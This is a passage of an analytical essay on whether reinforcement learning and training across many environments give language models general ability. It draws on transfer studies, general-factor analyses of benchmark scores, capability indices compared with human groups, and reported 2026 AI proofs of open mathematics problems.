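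This is good evidence that RLVR can teach a model a procedure it could not carry out before, but the model needed help that suited the task. Practice on another family of puzzles about spotting colour patterns also worked as a stepping stone, while practice on an equally hard family about reading colours as numbers did not. On a harder family, partial credit never led to a complete solution. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports new spatial skills in models that handle images, on problems where the base model had no working solutions. Those skills carried over to realistic maps, although the difficulty a model could reach on artificial puzzles did not carry over directly.

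Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right because they started from different models. If a model already produces complete solutions sometimes, RLVR mostly makes them more frequent. If it knows every step but rarely combines them, RLVR can teach the combination, provided that some complete solutions appear during training. If it lacks the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that could carry out each step reliably failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough for them to start improving.

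In long tasks, it is also hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can produce new complex abilities by improving the simple steps they consist of. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the task about twice in ten million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds 21% of the time. The pass@256 test would count this as a new ability, although the model only got better at steps it could already do.

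So the sceptic can't rely on the claim that RLVR adds nothing. The sceptic can still object that RLVR needs a route from what a model can do to what it can't yet do, and that a person chose the route in most of these experiments. The dispute also concerns tasks the model trained on or others of the same kind, while Premise 2 is about other kinds of task.

### Transfer to changed rules and other subjects

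Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on two tasks and then tested them under changed rules. In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, lowered it to 3.4%. In the second task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step in the test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

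The paper's title overstates this result. Reinforcement learning did much better than fine-tuning, but its 15% score is still low for simple arithmetic with one altered rule. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked only after some fine-tuning had taught the model to answer in the right format.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between much less similar tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model only on mathematics, then tested it on other subjects too. With reinforcement learning, its average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its score on programming problems rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its score on difficult science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. Fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions to the same mathematics problems gave similar gains in science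 but lowered the programming score to 21.9%. It also lowered the average on four tests of conversation, common sense and following instructions from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised that average to 53.2%.

These results count against a strict version of premise 2, since practice in one subject did help in others. The size of the effect is harder to judge because training started from a base model, which often fails to answer in the form a test requires. On a planning benchmark, the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% with reinforcement learning and to 68.6% with fine-tuning. Since two such different methods produced nearly the same gain, the model may mainly have learned how to present an answer. Scores on medical exam questions, which depend more on knowledge, rose only from 37.6% to 40.2% with reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published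 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields.

Sun and colleagues tested how well a model's training transfers to different kinds of new task. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using six types of scene at the easiest level. It got 70–85% of new scenes right at that level, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% on the next and below 10% on the hardest. Its score on scenes that combined two types it had practised separately, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%. But it stayed near zero on scenes that needed a new idea, such as finding the starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever.

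Surge AI's results fit this pattern, though the company has an interest in showing that its environments work. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on its office tasks, a model gained 17.3 percentage points on held-out tasks from the same collection. It gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon, an outside benchmark with the same name as the training collection, and 5.3 and 3.5 points on two other outside benchmarks that test the use of software tools. The model improved on tasks it had not practised, but it gained much less on the outside benchmarks than on the company's own tasks.

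Practice on one task can make a model better at some variations of that task and worse at others. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (Brand, 2026), which describes a small experiment by James Brand, who is not an AI researcher, used reinforcement learning to teach a small model the Tower of Hanoi with three and four discs. The model began to solve some five-disc puzzles, which it had not practised, but it did worse than before training when the discs had to end up on a different peg. A longer run that included puzzles with up to six discs produced no progress on six or seven. Larger models might do better, and Brand tested only about ten positions for each of the larger puzzles.

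### Varying the number of environments

None of these studies tests whether breadth itself helps. For that, one has to vary the number of environments and see what happens on others that the model never entered. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a useful distinction between adding tasks inside one environment and adding environments. A thousand more orders in the same online shop teach a model that shop. A thousand different shops, each with its own rules, reward it for working out the rules of whichever shop it is in. In symbols, training on many environments aims to maximise

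J = E[V(E)], with E drawn from p(E)

where V(E) is how well the model does in environment E, and p(E) describes how often each kind of environment comes up. The formula also shows what a sceptic can say in reply. A high J means that the model does well on average in environments drawn from p(E), and it promises nothing about environments of a kind that p(E) leaves out.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest design so far. It uses 400 small, handwritten environments, each of which generates endless problems of one type, such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku or finding an integral, and makes them harder as the model improves. Models were trained on up to 256 of these environments and tested on 50 others. Training on more environments consistently improved performance on the 50 unpractised ones, for several starting models.

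Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had already trained, in *ProRL*, until it stopped improving much. The model's average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points when they continued its old training with more than three times as much computation. This shows that more varied tasks can help when more of the same training does little, but the gain is modest, and part of it may come from the adjustable difficulty. The 50 test environments were also a random selection from the same collection, so they resembled the training environments in style and format.

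Variety in training problems can matter more than quantity. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on 25,000 real contest problems and another on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, with tasks such as predicting a program's output and working backwards from an output to an input. The second copy did better on mathematics benchmarks, which neither had practised.

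*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Renmin University, reports the longest published curve of agents' scores against the number of training environments. The team automatically generated 1,978 environments, each with its own database and software tools. They trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, and tested them on four sets of outside tasks. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came before 500 environments, and the score kept rising more slowly after that.

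This more than doubled the score, but three details weaken it as evidence of general ability. About half of the total gain across the four sets came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. All four sets involve calling software tools, as did the training. The scores with no environments match those of the original model, before it had imitated 40,000 worked examples from a larger ByteDance model, so some of the rise may be due to imitation. The trained eight-billion-parameter model did beat its original on Chollet's second set of ARC puzzles, which look nothing like office software, but it solved only 6.5% of them.

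Smaller studies also find that training on more environments helps. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments and found that going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. The first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if every environment were equally useful. The result therefore doesn't by itself show diminishing returns, as the paper suggests it does.

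DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model provides better evidence about the kinds of training environment than about their number. The company generated more than 1,800 environments, and a model trained on those artificial tasks alone improved on three outside benchmarks of tool use. A version whose reinforcement learning covered only programming and web search did not improve on them. This favours broad training over narrow training, but it also shows that a lot of practice in programming and search did little for related office tasks.

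Diminishing returns don't prove the sceptics right. Pretraining has them too, since each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much text and computation, yet LLMs became far more general as pretraining was scaled up. The useful measure is the gain from each doubling of the number of environments. Going from 500 to 1,978 environments is about two doublings, which is too few to tell whether that gain is shrinking or holding steady.

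### Two readings of the same evidence

The AI commentator Vladimir Nesov attributes the pattern to differences between the two stages of training. Pretraining covers almost everything, but it gives a model only a weak ability to work things out within a conversation. Nesov thinks RLVR really does make that ability strong, but only in subjects that the RLVR training covered well. In other subjects, the model falls back to the level it had after pretraining. People start with a higher general ability to handle something new, so they can often reason well about a subject before they know much about it.

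On this reading, adding environments fills in gaps one at a time. Nesov sees three ways past this limit: developers could find something better than today's pretraining, apply RLVR to far more subjects (probably by having models build the environments), or let models train automatically on what they encounter after release. Nesov isn't sure that any of these will work soon, and thinks AI that could run a whole economy might be 10 or 20 years away.

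Critics of this view reply that some habits learned in RLVR are useful almost anywhere. A model learns to divide a problem into parts, check its own work and recognise which of its methods are unreliable. These habits matter most in long tasks, where small errors compound as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

The transfer studies fit neither account perfectly. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training improved programming by 11 points, which would not have happened if models fell all the way back to their earlier level outside the practised subjects. But if shared habits accounted for most of the improvement, it is hard to see why DeepSeek's programming and search practice gave no benefit in other tool use. I don't think this evidence rules out a version of Nesov's view in which ability declines gradually with distance from the practised subjects.

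Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that reinforcement learning generalises poorly, but attribute this to its small scale. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, they compare it with language models before 2020, when developers had to fine-tune a model separately for each task. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on much more text, could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. They expect the same to happen with reinforcement learning once models train on thousands of varied environments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds such environments.

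Barnett and colleagues measure training tasks by how long they would take a person. DeepSeek-R1 practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each would take a person about six years without a break. To use as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, developers would need roughly 10,000 years of such work. Barnett and colleagues propose having models rebuild existing software from a detailed description, since a computer can check whether the copy behaves like the original.

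By this measure, the published experiments are tiny. Dong and colleagues used about 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks, or two or three for each environment. Even if each task would take a person an hour, the total is only seven months of continuous work. So their modest results can't refute the forecast. But one weakness of the forecast is that 10,000 years of copying software would still be practice in software, whereas GPT-3's text covered nearly every subject people write about. Barnett and colleagues concede that the resulting models might be sophisticated programmers but not competent at high-level management.

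In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an industry was building environments for AI companies to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, because they learn on the job. Patel argued that if models were about to learn that way too, there would be little point in building these skills in beforehand, and if they weren't, human-level AI was not close.

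Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Patel in a February 2026 interview that developers train models in many environments to get generalisation, not to cover every skill, just as nobody expects pretraining text to contain every sentence a model will need. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised badly, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, generalised better. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it moved from competition mathematics to programming and then to many other tasks.

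The purchases are weak evidence for either man's view, because a company would buy thousands of environments whether each taught only one skill or their variety built general ability. A better test would be how much practice a model needs on each new program. If it needs as much on the 1,001st as it did on the tenth, Patel is right that the companies are buying separate skills.

### The curve that would decide it

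An experiment could distinguish between these views by training copies of one model on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 environments. Every copy would get the same number of attempts and the same computation, because otherwise more environments would also mean more practice. Before training, the researchers would choose test tasks that differ from the training environments to varying degrees. If the environments all involved software, the most similar tests might use unfamiliar programs, and the least similar might involve negotiating a contract or planning a biology experiment.

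If premise 2 is true, scores on the tests nearest to the training tasks should rise with the number of environments, while scores on the furthest tests stay nearly flat. Amodei and Mechanize should expect the furthest scores to rise too, by a worthwhile amount with each doubling. Each copy would practise any one environment less as the number grew, so its scores on the training tasks might even fall. If a copy got worse at the training tasks but better at the furthest tests, that would be strong evidence of general ability. The researchers should also record how many examples a model needs to learn each new task, because needing only a few was what made GPT-3 impressive.

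Existing studies cover parts of this design. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of environments and held some back. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) gives every model the same 7,680 training samples and reserves 30 of its 200 environments for testing, but it uses a four-billion-parameter model, and the reserved environments come from the same pool as the rest. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the number of environments up to tens of thousands, holds the amount of practice fixed and tests on tasks chosen in advance to be very different from the training tasks. The companies that could afford to run it on a leading model have commercial reasons to keep the result private.

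## Do a model's abilities rise together?

The companies that could afford that experiment publish benchmark scores, as do outside evaluators. These scores allow an indirect test of premise 2. If training builds general ability, models that are better at mathematics should also be better at office work. Researchers mostly find this pattern, but several factors other than general ability would also produce it.

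### How to find a general factor

A correlation measures how closely scores on two tests move together. To compute it, one first subtracts the average from every score on a test and divides by the standard deviation, so that all tests are on the same scale. If zᵢ₁ and zᵢ₂ are model i's adjusted scores on two tests, the correlation across N models is

r = (1/N) · Σᵢ zᵢ₁ · zᵢ₂

It is 1 if the scores rise in exact proportion, 0 if they show no such relation, and negative if models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. A correlation matrix is a table of these numbers for every pair of tests. Here is one for three tests that all correlate at 0.7:

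| | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Law | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

A principal component replaces several scores with one weighted sum, G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The first principal component uses the weights that make G vary as much as possible across models. In this example the tests are interchangeable, so each weight is 1/√3. The variance of G is the sum of all nine entries in the table divided by three, which is (3 + 6 × 0.7)/3 = 2.4. Each adjusted test has a variance of 1, so their variances add up to 3, and the first component accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of that total. The other two components account for 10% each.

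That share depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. The first component's share would be 33% for three unrelated tests but only 10% for ten, so the same share implies stronger correlations when there are more tests.

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain this. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single dimension, called a general factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores.

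### One large factor in the scores

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used principal components to reduce each model's many benchmark scores to a few numbers, then predicted from those numbers how models would do on other tasks. The blogger Scott Alexander cites their finding that a single factor explained about 80% of the variance in scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

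Later studies using other tests also found that one factor dominates. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 LLMs on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. They also used parallel analysis, a standard check that compares the factors with those in randomly generated scores, and found only one factor larger than chance would produce.

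Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch AI's write-up reverses these two figures in one place.) So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Some comparisons use as few as five models.

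In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI examined what remains in benchmark scores once the general factor is removed. That factor accounted for about half the variance, which is a lot for such a large and varied set of benchmarks. However, many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform.

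A much smaller second component had positive weights for tests in which a model operates software over many steps. Its weights were negative for tests of video and visual understanding and for the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's priorities at the time. The company had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the weakness in mathematics may not have lasted.

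### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks become useless for comparing models when nearly every model gets full marks, and few models from 2020 and 2026 have taken the same tests. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to put them on one scale anyway. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

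score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and estimated GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

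The best models' estimated ability rose by about 0.55 a year. That doesn't show that their abilities rose together, because the formula gives each model only one ability. Better evidence is how well that one number reproduces the model's scores on separate benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. The errors differed by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity.

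### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, grouped models by release period and repeated the analysis for each group. The four tests were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
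| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest when every company was improving its models the same way, by training larger networks on more text, and that it weakened as companies began to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use.

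The 64% figure is weak evidence. If four models got random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few models leave little room for other patterns. Krakauer says that the last group is too small to test and treats its result as a description. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests. When all the models score above 90%, a few badly worded questions can determine their ranking, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

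The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is better supported. Both groups had a general factor larger than chance would produce, and adding a fifth test, on graduate-level science, gave a similar drop, from 92% to 77%. But each percentage comes from only seven or eight models, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the change.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five tests. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of trade-offs between abilities that the general factor had hidden, but most of the average follows from the arithmetic. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so subtracting the factor was almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five equally variable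 tests, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists. Krakauer's grouping of the tests is more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics was still grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### Why separate skills can rise together

Suppose a company releases one model a year for six years and trains each for three unrelated skills. Each year, separate practice on each skill adds ten points to its score, and luck moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of five points. Across the six models, any two skills correlate at about 0.92 and the first principal component holds about 95% of the variance, even though practising one skill never improved the others.

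For this reason, a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations between tests. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any test would rank in the same order. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. Across all 22 models with complete scores on the four tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 93% to 81%. That is still a strong general factor, so release dates don't explain all of the correlation.

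Models released in the same month also differ in size and cost. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns makes the same criticism of the 2024 work by Ruan and colleagues. If this is right, the factor has a real cause that affects many skills at once, because a larger network learns nearly everything in its training data better. A sceptic can accept this, since a larger network can lower the loss on every task that has a term in the weighted average that pretraining minimises. The sceptic's claim is about tasks that have no term in that average.

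Developers can also produce a general factor by working on every ability at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of that work for every release because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

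Even if models of the same age, size and training shared a strong general factor, it need not come from a single mechanism. Psychologists have argued about this since at least 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise when each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. For example, a law exam and a medical exam both require an LLM to read a long question, keep track of exceptions and answer in the right form. Models' scores on the two would correlate even if their knowledge of law had nothing to do with their knowledge of medicine. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models, but Krakauer notes that they concluded it was better described as achievement than as intelligence.

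Large samples don't remove these problems. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each of six benchmarks described the answers best. Many of the entries are modified versions of a few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. The researchers also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

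Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test by adapting three tests that psychologists use on patients. Across ten models, the average score on the three correlated at 0.86 with the average on ordinary benchmarks. But scores on one part, visual puzzles in which the model completes a grid of patterns, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Those scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, though across only six models. So most of what these tests measure rises with the general factor, while abstract visual reasoning may be partly separate. The transfer experiments are better evidence about causes, because they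 change a model's training and then measure what else improves.

### Adding people to the scale

A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not how they compare with people. Models can improve at every task together and still be far above human level at some and below it at others.

A single ability scale no longer works once people take the same tests as models. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, whoever has the higher ability should score higher on every benchmark. But most people solve nearly all of the easier abstract puzzles and score little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

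A September 2026 extension of the index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and replaces the single difference in the formula with a weighted sum:

expected score = c + (1 − c) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The weights a₁ to a₄ set how much a benchmark depends on each ability, d is its difficulty, and c is the score one would get by guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each:

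| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the best models |

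On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts 81.2%. The gap was wider on a chemistry test, where the best model scored 80.9% and experts 43.3%. Both tests reward breadth of recall more than skill at scientific research. Every model measured on this kind of ability since 2023 scored above the human groups, long before any model could do a scientist's job.

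If recent trends continue in a straight line, the best models will match experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028, and they will overtake committees of experts on long tasks by mid-2027. These dates are uncertain because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the human scores for long tasks came from a handful of measurements. Six of ten runs of the analysis gave the results above, while the other four placed the best models still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

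The extension predicts missing scores much better than a single scale does, which is good evidence that people and models differ in more than one ability. It is weaker evidence that a model's abilities rise together, because the researchers had too few scores to get a stable answer without assuming that each new release in a family of models would probably be better than the last. Scores can override that assumption, but where they are missing, the assumption itself produces some of the upward movement.

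The same kind of problem can be easy or hard for a model depending on how it is presented. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models pattern puzzles as pictures and as strings of symbols, and the models generally did better with symbols. People seem to find the symbols harder. In a small trial, they solved only about 44% of the symbol puzzles, while an earlier study by other researchers found that people solved about 81% of the picture puzzles. In another of the team's tests, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. People scored 98% when they could see a record of earlier moves. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version even with the full record. GPT-5's score on a picture version rose from 63% to 99% when it also received a text description that contained no new information. These were 2025 models, and no more than 11 people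 took any of the new tests, but the gaps are large.

### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined, but set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). One objection, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is that predictions of superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn some things about the world only by observation and experiment. He also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

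Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that his argument needs nothing more precise. He pointed out that researchers have found general factors in rats and primates as well as people, and cited work by Ruan and colleagues and the Epoch Capabilities Index as evidence of a general factor in AI. He recalled that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome simple failures, such as not knowing how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could answer such questions.

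Alexander mocked the idea that a quantity with several dimensions can't be extrapolated by citing a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because size has no single meaning. A snake, for instance, is long but not tall. Yet nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than a person. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an imprecise word can't be used at all. But a cruise ship is bigger than a person in every dimension, while the best LLMs of 2026 are still more like the snake, ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others.

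Pinker's point about mechanisms is also weaker than it may seem, because a system can be bad at some problems and still be better at them than any person. Superintelligence requires being better than people in virtually every field, which is a much lower standard than being good at everything. Limits on what anyone can learn without experiments apply to human scientists too. Pinker continued the argument in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a much longer essay that also discusses consciousness and altruism.

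### Will every ability clear human level?

Alexander accepts that AI is "spiky", his word for jagged, and that models are currently better than people at many things and worse at others. He argues that if AI keeps improving, it should eventually overtake people even at the things it is relatively bad at.

A model will eventually match the best people at every skill if each of its skills keeps improving until it reaches their level. The date depends on the skill that takes longest. If a model is 30 points below the best people at some skill, it catches up in three years by gaining ten points a year, but takes 30 years if it gains only one, however fast its other skills improve. If its score levels off ten points below theirs, it never catches up.

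Alexander expects progress to level off at some point, but sees no good reason to think this will happen just below human level. That is reasonable if one underlying ability governs all the others, because only that ability's limit matters. It is less convincing if models have many separate abilities with different limits. If there were 100, each with an independent 95% chance of levelling off above human level, the chance that all 100 would do so would be about 0.6%. The true chance would be higher, because real abilities aren't that independent and a superintelligent model could remain below human level in a few of them. But Alexander's argument is strongest in Epoch AI's deep world, where one ability underlies the rest, and benchmark scores can't establish that we live in that world.

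In the contingent world, jaggedness could still shrink, because developers can work on whatever their models do badly. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how much developers can add to the training data, but expects that they will have to pay for each improvement separately. Jaggedness would then keep shrinking only as long as investment kept growing, and developers would first have to notice each weakness. A benchmark on which the best models do very badly quickly attracts attention, which helps developers notice the weakness and gives them a reason to train for the benchmark.

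That publicity makes it hard to tell whether jaggedness is disappearing. People pay more attention to tests that current models fail, so models look more uneven than they are on most tasks. When models later pass those tests, the improvement may come from training aimed at them, which makes the models' other abilities look stronger than they are. If models surpass human experts on abstract puzzles in 2027, as the straight-line forecast suggests, they will have closed a well-known gap. Improvement from one generation to the next on weaknesses that nobody had identified when developers trained the models would be stronger evidence that jaggedness is disappearing. Researchers could check for this by writing new tests and giving them to several generations of older models.

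## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show?

An open problem in mathematics is close to a test that nobody could have trained a model to pass, because the training data can't contain an answer that nobody has found. Between May and December 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems, in many cases with no human help beyond the question. These proofs show that an LLM can go beyond everything people have done in a field where it has trained heavily. It is harder to say whether the models invented new concepts, and a proof alone cannot show that the ability carries over to other kinds of work.

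### What the systems proved

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. He believed that a grid-like arrangement was essentially the best possible. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a better one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the company made this discovery while evaluating an unreleased model, and described ten more results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) attributes those ten to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a remark by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

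On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours, which is about 100 years of combined working time if all of them ran throughout. People were close to the same result. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that their work followed a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

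The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced the manuscripts. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent and took an average of three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. The prompt told the model to give a full solution even if the problem was open. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a ranking by which the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. These include the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate answers to optimisation problems, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI departed from its standard procedure.

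The full Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, took more human direction. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Lean specialists confirmed the next day that the proof is valid and that it proves the statement Riemann made. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force.

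On 4 December OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching must also match it smoothly. The model constructed infinitely many spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly. The papers total about 465 pages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

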